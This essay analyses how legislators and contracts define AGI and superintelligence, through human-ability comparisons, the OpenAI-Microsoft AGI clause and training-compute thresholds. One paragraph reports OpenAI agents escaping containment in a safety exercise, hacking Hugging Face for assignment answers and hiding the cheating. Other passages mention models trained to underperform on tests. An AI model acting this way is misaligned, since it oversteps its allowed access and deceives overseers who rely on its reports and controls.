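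Strong everyday concepts make both life and intelligence hard to define. Many people are sure that a mule is alive, whatever a definition implies, and they have similar intuitions about intelligence. Chollet notes that people readily see intelligence in language and tool use but not in the equally complex camouflage of an octopus. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how the target for humanlike intelligence also shifts whenever machines improve. A jury applying the ordinary meaning of the word in 2030 might therefore exempt from regulation a system that would have astonished a jury in 2020.

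NASA had to choose instruments for the Viking landers before anyone knew what Martian life would be like, and legislators have to decide now, without a theory of general intelligence, whether developers may build more powerful systems. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, estimates that the effective computation available for AI, counting better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, is growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, effective computation would increase ten-billionfold, and legislators who had waited for a theory would be regulating a very different industry.

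### Where the comparison fails

AI developers can read a statute and change a system so that it falls just outside a definition, whereas microbes on Mars could not change themselves in response to NASA's mission plans. Developers could train a model to do badly in one of the domains that count, or split it into two products. Krakauer notes that AI companies already optimise their models for known tests, which creates a feedback loop that psychologists do not face when they test people. The legal age of adulthood works so well partly because a teenager cannot change his date of birth.

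Legg and Hutter noticed the same weakness in definitions that consist of tests. A mathematician can check a string of digits for patterns, but if "random" meant only "passes these checks", someone could construct a regular string that passed them all. They conclude that a definition should capture the concept fully, even though the tests for it will be imperfect. This advice causes a problem in law, because companies need to know which tests officials will use. Publishing the tests helps companies comply, but it also makes cheating easier for dishonest ones.

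AI also changes much faster than life does. The bacteria that a lander might find have probably been much the same for millions of years, so scientists can correct one mission's mistakes in the next. AI tests become useless within months as models approach full marks, according to Krakauer, and researchers replace them. Scientists can keep revising tentative criteria, as Cleland recommends, with little effect on anyone else. But legislatures are slow to amend statutes, and a company might begin a two-year project under one definition and finish it under another.

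Penalties make precision more important. A vague criterion for life leads to arguments among astrobiologists, but a vague criminal statute may send someone to prison without fair warning. This does not necessarily support waiting for a theory, because an exact theory may not give clear notice. Universal intelligence is an exact definition, but no developer could use it to find out whether a planned system would be legal. A cruder rule would be fairer to companies if they could check in advance whether they complied.

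Intelligence may also be a matter of degree. *On the Measure of Intelligence* says that general intelligence is "not a binary property", and Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum on which AGI and superintelligence have no precise boundaries. More than half of the 68 definitions of life that Bender and colleagues collected also treated life as a matter of degree. But few things on Earth today are halfway between a rock and a bacterium, while AI companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the one before. An AI regulator would therefore routinely face borderline cases, which biologists rarely do.

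Doker's objection that no single scale can rank two minds may apply especially strongly to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, in patterns unlike those we know from people.

If general intelligence comes in degrees, a theory of it would give legislators less than molecular theory gave chemists. The theory of heat explains what temperature is and how to measure it, but it does not determine how hot a workshop may become before an employer must send staff home. Someone has to set that limit by weighing the workers' health against the cost of stopping work. A theory of intelligence could similarly provide a much better way to measure intelligence, but legislators would still have to choose the level at which regulation applies.

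## Definitions by comparison with human ability

Legislators who must set a level of ability usually choose the human one. This requires no theory of intelligence, since officials can watch people and machines attempt the same task. Unlike a computation threshold, a human standard should also keep its meaning as developers learn to build stronger models with fewer chips. But the reach of the law then depends on a few words, such as "match", "most" and "human", and a drafter can change one without many readers noticing.

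### The Sanders-Casar ban, clause by clause

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, almost three weeks before they published its text. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described AI that would surpass human intelligence. Their summary also covered systems that only match people, but other reports on the bill itself agree with Stan that matching people is not enough. Roll Call describes AI that "exceeds human cognition across domains". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press story based on an advance copy, also uses "exceeds".

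Suppose officials agree on 100 tasks, and a system clearly beats people at 40 of them, ties with them at 35 and loses at 25. The summary's definition would ban the system because it matches or exceeds people at 75 tasks. The text's definition would not, because the system exceeds people at only 40 tasks, which is less than most. The summary's "broad range" is also looser than the text's "most". A system that equalled people at 30 very different tasks and failed at the other 70 might still match them across a broad range of tasks, but not at most of them.

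The number of ties depends partly on how many attempts the examiner tests. If a system succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts at a task and people succeed in 12 of 20, a careful examiner would call it a tie, because the difference could easily be luck. If the same rates of 70 and 60 per cent held over 2,000 attempts each, the examiner could be confident that the system was better. A small test therefore favours the developer if the statute says "exceeds", because the prosecutor cannot prove a difference, but it can favour the prosecutor if the statute says "match", because the prosecutor may present the lack of a clear difference as a match. A statute can prevent this by fixing a margin, for example by counting any result within five percentage points of the human one as a match.

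The choice between the two versions may already affect products on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company's new Astra model could qualify as AGI. If he is right, the summary's definition would make Astra an illegal superintelligence, while the text would permit it unless it also beat people in most domains. Under the summary, a new federal agency would supervise the destruction of superintelligence, and the broader definition might require it to begin with models that people use at work. Companies that broke the ban would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

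The summary also covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. Without that phrase, a developer could release a model slightly below the threshold and leave customers to improve it. But the phrase requires officials to judge how capable a model could become after others modify it, and how much work counts as easy. That depends on who makes the change, since a well-funded laboratory might need an afternoon for one that a hobbyist could never make.

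A system can also count as superintelligence without any comparison with people, if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. According to the summary, this includes "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing one. A program that flooded an election with convincing forgeries might do so, though a defence lawyer would argue that undermining counts only as a means of disempowering humanity. Press accounts of the bill's text mention destroying humanity as well as disempowering it, but don't mention the government.

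Nobody can test whether a system could overpower a state by letting it try, so officials would have to infer this from lesser abilities. Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which, according to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their cheating. The incident is evidence of skill at hacking and coordination, but it doesn't show how close such agents are to being able to overpower a state. That ability also depends on what a system can access. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer and very dangerous with access to banks and power stations, so customers could turn a lawful system into an unlawful one by connecting it to other systems.

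The penalties apply to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the bill's prohibitions, which may make some cases easier to prove. A prosecutor who could not show that a half-finished system beat people in most domains might still use a company's plans and messages to show that its managers meant to build one that did. Several AI companies have publicly described superintelligence as their goal. A company that was careful about what it wrote down would be harder to convict.

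The definition would matter little at first to companies at the frontier, because the bill would also pause work on the largest models whatever their abilities. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had set rules. After that, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call, the company would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release. The definition of superintelligence would then determine which plans the department had to refuse.

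The bill at least defines "superintelligence", a word that politicians use loosely. In the week Sanders and Casar introduced it, President Trump said he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. If the public followed him, a ban that relied on the word's ordinary meaning would become far broader.

### The same words in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Most of the summary's comparison with people appeared a year earlier in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), known as S. 2938. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

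- it can let a device or program work autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives;
- it can let a device or program "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour;
- it can let a device or program potentially change or improve its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control, posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

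The two documents share the phrase "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and the clause about easy modification, so Sanders and Casar's staff probably started from Hawley and Blumenthal's older definition. That definition covers a system that only matches people if it also works autonomously and can escape control by altering itself. It would exclude a model that answered any question as well as an expert but never acted by itself. Sanders and Casar's definition has neither condition. They also widened their ban by putting a system's ability to modify its own functions on a separate list of "precursor characteristics" that are enough to make the system illegal.

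The older definition is vague. Its third characteristic requires only that a system could "potentially" have an ability that "could plausibly" defeat human control, which a determined official could find in many programs. But the bill does not ban building superintelligence. It requires developers whose models pass a threshold of computation to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over code, training data and the models themselves if the department requests them. A developer that refuses, or releases a model without complying, faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

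The term "artificial superintelligence" appears only in the instructions to the officials who run the programme. They must help Congress judge whether controlled AI systems could become superintelligent, and draw up options for preventing or managing that, possibly including nationalisation. An official who reads the definition too broadly will write a report that overstates the risk, but this does not affect developers, at least until Congress acts on the report.

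The same bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" so broadly that it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions. A chatbot that replies in English after its user told it to use French would fit. In a data-collection programme, this creates some unnecessary paperwork, but a criminal law with the same definition would make most software companies offenders. Adams and colleagues found that congressional staff tend to copy old definitions, so a definition written for a study could well end up in a ban.

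Supporters of an international ban have proposed a much stricter comparison. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes superintelligence as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". The table compares the definitions.

| Definition | Compared with people, the system must | Across | Other conditions |
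|---|---|---|---|
| Summary by Sanders and Casar | match or exceed them | a broad range of domains or tasks | none, and a system able to disempower humanity also counts |
| Text of their bill, as Stan reports it | exceed them | most domains or tasks | none, and a system able to destroy or disempower humanity also counts |
| S. 2938, from the U.S. Senate | match or exceed them | most domains or tasks | long autonomous work, and a capacity to escape control by modifying itself |
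| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | be substantially smarter | all cognitive tasks | none |

The treaty's wording would fail as the trigger for a ban. A company could avoid the ban by pointing to a single mental task that people still did better, and by the time no such task was left, the ban would be too late. The wording makes more sense as a description of the danger the treaty is meant to prevent, provided that other rules stop development well before that point.

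### Orders to plan for AGI

Section 1535 of the US defence act for 2026 orders the Defense Department to plan for AGI. A Senate bill from July 2025, S. 2604, is a good guide to what such planning involves. It would have set up an AGI steering committee by 1 April 2026. According to the text on the website Bill Sponsor, the members would have included the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy heads of the armed services and several under secretaries. A summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50 says the committee was to analyse where AI technologies that could lead to AGI were heading, assess their military uses and adversaries' abilities, and write a strategy for adopting AGI.

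A committee can do this work without a statutory definition of AGI. It can choose one meaning or plan for several. For example, one chapter of its report might cover systems that equal an average office worker, and another might cover systems that outperform every scientist. If Congress finds that the committee misunderstood the task, it can send the report back, and the mistake carries no criminal penalty.

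A ban gives a developer no such second chance, and the developer cannot comply with two meanings when one permits what the other forbids. The developer also faces an opponent in court, whereas a planning committee answers to people who want it to succeed.

Leaving AGI undefined can still make planning worse. A committee that thinks of AGI as very remote may conclude that there is nothing to do, and one that takes its idea of AGI from a supplier may recommend buying that supplier's product. An assessment of whether a rival country is close to AGI could affect how a great deal of money is spent, and two analysts with the same intelligence reports could reach opposite conclusions because they meant different things by AGI. The committee should therefore write down the definition it uses, but Congress doesn't need to write one for it.

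### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract has already made large sums depend on whether AGI exists. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike most legislative definitions, this one could be applied without counting domains, because an economist could weight each task by what employers pay for it. However, this method would give little or no weight to abilities that employers rarely or never pay for, such as planning the overthrow of a government.

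Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. OpenAI said on its website that Microsoft's licences covered only technology developed before AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. The aim was to keep such a powerful technology under the control of OpenAI's non-profit parent. But OpenAI had a strong interest in the board's decision, since declaring AGI would have freed it from obligations to its largest backer. The charter's wording would have given Microsoft plenty of room to contest such a declaration.

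In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a definition of general intelligence that was easier to measure, the ability to generate $100 billion in profits. According to The Information, that was about the maximum owed to OpenAI's earliest investors. The figure protected Microsoft, which could expect a return before it lost access to OpenAI's technology. It was a poor proxy for general intelligence, because a mediocre chatbot with enough advertising might earn $100 billion, while a brilliant system that its owner gave away would earn nothing. It also still required judgement, because somebody had to estimate how much a system could earn.

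In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a new agreement under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have achieved AGI. The agreement also reduced the consequences of such a finding. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would continue to share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

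In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed AGI from the revenue terms as well. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs to 2032. Fixed dates now determine most of what the definition of AGI was originally meant to determine.

This history is limited evidence against functional definitions. Only two parties had to agree, both had excellent lawyers, and neither had to convince a jury, yet they replaced a description of AGI with a sum of money, then with a panel, and finally with dates. They did so partly for reasons unrelated to the definition, since OpenAI was restructuring and both sides had commercial reasons to want a predictable relationship. Legislators can't simply copy the solution. A date works in a contract about money because the parties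 mainly want to know when payments stop, but a ban on dangerous systems has to identify the systems.

### Whether today's models match people

If the summary's wording were law in December 2026 and a prosecutor had to show that the strongest models match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", she would probably begin with mathematics. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The proof shows that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer has checked it. Human mathematicians had worked on the problem for decades.

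A developer arguing that its model falls short of human ability could cite *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026 by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, and they had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

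Both witnesses could be entirely right. The prosecutor and the defence would be using different meanings of "human", of "tasks" and of "match".

A definition could compare AI with an average adult, someone who does the task for a living, or the best person in the world, and the choice can change the result. Epoch compared the models with its own employees, whom it had hired for their skill at this work. An average adult would probably fail most of the same tasks, and by a wider margin than the models did. In one task, analysing a data centre, two Claude models reached the level Epoch would expect of a contractor, but not of an employee.

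"Human performance" is also ambiguous. It could mean what one person can do across all the tasks, or what specialists can do in each. No single person is a competent surgeon, tax lawyer and composer. A law that required a system to match the specialists in most fields would therefore apply only to systems that already outperform every individual human across those fields, even if the drafter chose "match" to cover systems at the human level.

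The choice of tasks matters as much. A computer can check each step of a mathematical proof, so a system can try many approaches and discard the failures. Research like Epoch's has no such check, and part of the skill is noticing that a result is uninteresting. The models would seem more capable if judged on a list with many checkable tasks than on a list of whole jobs.

The lawyers would also dispute what counts as a match. If only the best result counts, the models match people at mathematics, since one correct proof is enough. If typical results count, Epoch's averages are more relevant. An employee whose work averaged 82 per cent of the required standard might keep the job or lose it, depending on the employer. Officials would also have to decide whether to compare speed and cost. It is unclear whether ten thousand agents should be compared with one mathematician, a university department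 or the entire profession.

A single copy of a model may be lawful, but thousands of copies working together can do things that it cannot, so it may be unclear which system the law should assess. S. 2938 deals with this better than most bills because its definition covers AI that "can enable a device or software" to reach the human level. That would probably include a model that reaches it only as part of a large team. A statute that applied only to the model's own performance might not cover the team.

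Credit for the proof is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A court applying a test of ability would need to know how much people contributed to the proof, which a company's records might not show.

On the most natural reading of the summary, the prosecutor has the better case. Today's strongest models equal or surpass an average adult at a very broad range of mental tasks, including programming, translation, summarising documents and answering questions about law or medicine. She would also do well under the narrower text if the court compared the models with an average adult, whom they now beat in many domains and perhaps in most. If the court compared them with specialists doing whole jobs, the defence would win under either version.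 The difference between "match" in the summary and "exceeds" in the text therefore matters less than the choice of human standard, which neither version makes explicit.

American courts generally resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, so a judge would probably choose the demanding standard. The ban would then cover much less than its supporters hope. Drafters could avoid this by naming the comparison group in the statute, such as people with at least a year's experience in the occupation. For tasks, they could use the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, which lists the duties of each job. They would also have to set a margin for ties and decide how many copies of a model may work together in the test.

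Such a definition would be much fairer to developers, but it would still measure breadth of ability, while the law is mostly meant to address danger. A system could match office workers in hundreds of occupations without being able to hurt many people. The definition would also exclude a system that was bad at most jobs but excellent at designing viruses.

### The claim that AGI already exists

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, well before the Navier–Stokes proof, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that human-level AI has arrived. They treat general intelligence as enough breadth and depth of ability across different kinds of thinking. A system doesn't have to be perfect or able to do everything, since no human is, and it doesn't have to be built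 like a person.

Chen and his co-authors begin with the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time. They add that models have since solved difficult mathematical problems and helped with scientific research, which is more than we require of most people before we call them intelligent.

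They also answer several objections. One is that models invent facts, and they reply that people have false memories too. Another is that models have no bodies, and they reply that Stephen Hawking did physics while dealing with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. A third is that a child learns from far less data than a model does. They reply that what matters is whether a system has an ability, and that a slow learner who becomes an expert is still an expert.

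The disagreement is sharpest over that last answer. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so by his definition a model that needed a large part of the internet to acquire its skills has shown much less intelligence than those skills suggest. No experiment can settle the disagreement, because both sides accept the facts about how models learn.

Gopnik would reject their conclusion on the different ground that people do not have general intelligence either. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Chen and his co-authors attribute the gap between such opinions and the models' performance partly to inconsistent definitions, and partly to fear and commercial interests. The survey is now a poor guide because it asked for a forecast, and models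 have improved a great deal since.

Epoch's results mostly don't bear on the argument of Chen and his co-authors, who set the bar at what ordinary people can do. A person can fall short of a specialised research group's standard and still have general intelligence. The results do count against the claim that AI can take over most skilled work, which is close to what OpenAI's charter means by AGI. One could consistently hold that AGI arrived some time ago by the standard of the *Nature* comment but has not arrived by the standard of the charter.

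Chen and his co-authors also distinguish general intelligence from superintelligence, which they do not claim exists. A law that defines superintelligence as AI that matches human ability removes that distinction. Legislators who were persuaded by the *Nature* comment and voted for the summary's wording would ban models already in use, whether or not they meant to.

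## Thresholds of training compute

Legislators in the EU and the United States often decide which models a law covers by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, rather than by comparing models with people. This proxy works only if the models trained with the most compute are also the ones legislators want to regulate.

### How developers count operations

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training runs the model over text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each next token, and the computer then adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. Predicting takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. This gives an approximate formula:

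C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, counting repeats. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this formula to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens of training text, which gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula should count only the parameters in use.

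A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. One image generator in the guidelines took 200,000 hours of chip time to train, on chips that can each perform 300 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, its training took about 10^23 operations.

The total also depends on what the developer has to include. For the EU's higher threshold, the Commission counts fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) and the computation used to produce any training text that the developer generates privately. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computation for all 100. It may leave out safety testing and failed experiments that only taught its staff something. Estimates may be off by 30 per cent, so a developer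 could in good faith report 9 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

### The numbers in law

| Law or bill | Training compute | What follows above that figure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | more than 10^23 | the model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or images or video from text |
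| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | the Act presumes that the model has "high impact capabilities", and its provider must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 | the model is a frontier model |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | the model is a frontier model |
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | more than 10^26 | the developer must join a federal testing programme |
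| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | more than 10^26 | the model is a frontier model |
| FRONTIER Act | more than 10^26 | the model is a frontier model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | 10^25 or more | work on the model must pause |

Each increase of one in the exponent multiplies the computation by ten. Nvidia's H100, a chip included in the guidelines, performs about 500 trillion operations a second at half its top speed. If renting one costs $2 an hour, 10^23 operations cost roughly $110,000, 10^25 cost $11 million and 10^26 cost $110 million. At those prices, a university department might pass the lowest threshold, but only a well-funded company could pass the highest.

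The 10^26 threshold had already appeared in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares it with the definitions in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047. Later drafters mostly kept the number. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the sponsors of S. 2938 set it high so that the bill would not reach routine commercial AI.

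Neither EU figure has changed since it took effect. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives 10^25 in the text as amended on 27 July 2026, and *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reported this figure unchanged in October. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gives 10^23 as the threshold for a general-purpose model.

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that several governments wanted a change, with France and Germany pressing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. By April 2026 the Commission had made no commitment. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months and called the figure a product of 2023.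 *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Center for Data Innovation, 2026) also argues that frontier rules are out of date.

### The two federal drafts

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment on 4 June 2026. Seven weeks later, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of the same project.

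Both texts define a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. That count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards its successes. As in SB 53, a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", but neither text gives a way to measure this generality. It must also be adaptable to many distinct tasks, which is close to the EU's definition.

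Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a company that trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before. Above $500 million, it is a "large" frontier developer. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws have no revenue condition for the lower of these two categories.

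The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that condition, so anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also faces assessments by an outside body licensed by the Commerce Department.

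Adding a spending test does not close the gap that SB 53 leaves for start-ups. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of its investors' money in three years and earned $20 million would not be "large" under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer counts as large only if it meets both the spending test and the revenue test.

The compute threshold has an even stronger effect than the financial thresholds. A company that spends $20 billion on a dozen models, none of them trained with more than 10^26 operations, is not a frontier developer under either text, whatever its revenue or spending. The Commerce Department could raise the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

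### How the EU identifies a general-purpose model

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Act does not specify how much generality, how wide a range, or what level of competence is required. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list the abilities a model must have, so its guidelines instead use a threshold of training compute and a condition about the model's output.

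To set the threshold, the Commission started from a remark in the Act's preamble that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. It then estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size. The estimates ran from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, and the Commission chose 10^23, a round number near the bottom of that range. Its consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). That draft relied partly on smaller models from universities and research non-profits, which the Commission later left out as unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. The Commission decided roughly whom to regulate and then chose a number to fit, without relying on any theory of generality.

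To meet the output condition, a model must be able to generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

Under the guidelines, a model that exceeds the threshold but "exceptionally" lacks generality is not a general-purpose model, and a model below the threshold can be one. Their examples of exceptions were all trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold. A model that only transcribes speech produces text, so it meets both conditions, but the Commission excludes it if transcription is all it can do competently. The same applies to models that read text aloud, sharpen blurry images, repair damaged pictures or write music to given lyrics. Models for chess and weather forecasting do not meet the condition on output.

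These cases are easy because a person can see that a transcriber does one thing. A model that translates between two hundred languages is harder to classify, because translation could count as one task or as thousands. Sanders and Casar's "most domains" raises the same counting problem. The word "competently" is also hard to apply. One of the Commission's examples is a model that makes sound effects and can also produce speech, but loses coherence within a short conversation. The Commission excludes it if it does only sound effects well, but does not say how coherent a conversation has to be to count as competent.

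The threshold is still useful because it settles the great majority of cases without argument. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and 126 more that might be. Most of them are probably ordinary language models whose generality nobody would dispute. Mistakes at this level also have fairly minor consequences. A provider has to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and providers of open models are exempt from some of this.

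The 10^25 threshold works differently, because it stands in for a comparison with other models. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". An official applying that definition needs to know which models are the most advanced, but not what intelligence is or how well people would perform. The standard rises as the leading models improve, and the Commission says the standard is not tied to any fixed level of ability. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can therefore argue that the model has fallen behind the leaders. The provider must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider cannot rely on safety measures in its argument, because a model with good safeguards still poses the underlying risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold,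 using other criteria.

### Why legislators like the number

A trigger based on a count of operations avoids most of the difficulties with human comparisons, such as choosing between an average adult and a specialist, dividing work into domains and deciding what counts as a tie. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* calls computation the most common way for laws to define frontier models and likens the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus.

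Developers also know early whether a model will cross the threshold. A company has to reserve chips before its main training run starts, and the Commission expects it to estimate the total compute then. If the estimate passes 10^25 operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, anyone updating SB 53's definition must consider whether developers can tell before training that it will cover them.

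An official can check a company's reported training compute against either the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on, or the records of the chips. A company that wanted to understate the figure would have to falsify both sets of evidence consistently. Tests of ability are easier to cheat, because a company can train a model to do badly on them.

Outsiders usually cannot check whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. AI companies keep their training compute secret from competitors, and few had publicly said that any model exceeded 10^26 operations when California passed its law, according to JD Supra. A regulator with the power to demand records could check.

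The case for compute thresholds also depends on the largest training runs producing the most capable models, a pattern that Caputo thought was ending. If he is right, training compute will still be easy to count but will no longer be a good guide to ability.

### What falling prices show

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Single examples can be far from the average. The cost of answering questions from a PhD-level science test with 75 per cent accuracy fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than eighteen months later, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual rate at five- to tenfold a year, and an earlier Epoch AI estimate ranged from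 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and the score.

These figures are prices for running a finished model, while a threshold counts the operations used to train it, so they don't show that a threshold goes out of date within a year or two. A price can fall because chips get cheaper, because engineers serve more customers from each chip, or because a company accepts a smaller profit, and none of these changes the number of operations used in training.

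A model that is cheaper to run can take more compute to train. Among the eight models in the Commission's guidelines, one has 3.8 billion parameters and another has 600 million. The smaller one does about a sixth of the arithmetic for each token it writes, so it should be much cheaper to run. But its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens instead of 3.3 trillion, and its training took 1.3 × 10^23 operations, compared with 7.5 × 10^22 for the larger model. Of the two, only the smaller model exceeds the EU's threshold.

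Still, some of the fall in price comes from developers learning to get the same ability from a smaller training run, and that does undermine a threshold. How fast this happens is disputed. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses how quickly developers can reduce the computation needed to match an existing model. One commenter thinks 60-fold is too high and the common estimate of threefold too low. The commenter also points out that estimates based only on the first stage of training leave out gains from later stages and from copying stronger models.

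If the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. If it falls 60-fold a year, the same drop would take less than seven months, which is shorter than most legislatures need to pass an amendment.

### The Claude models below 10^26

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports a statement made on 4 December 2026 by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some of them considerably fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also said that a 10^26 threshold alone can miss strong models, and that it had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside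 regulation.

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong discussion, adds that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so omitting them does not explain the low totals. The statement does not cover every model, however, and a commenter there thinks Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may well exceed 10^26 operations. If so, those models would still make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. But the plan required by the FRONTIER Act has to cover only frontier models, so it could leave out a Claude model that took 8 × 10^25 operations, however capable that model was.

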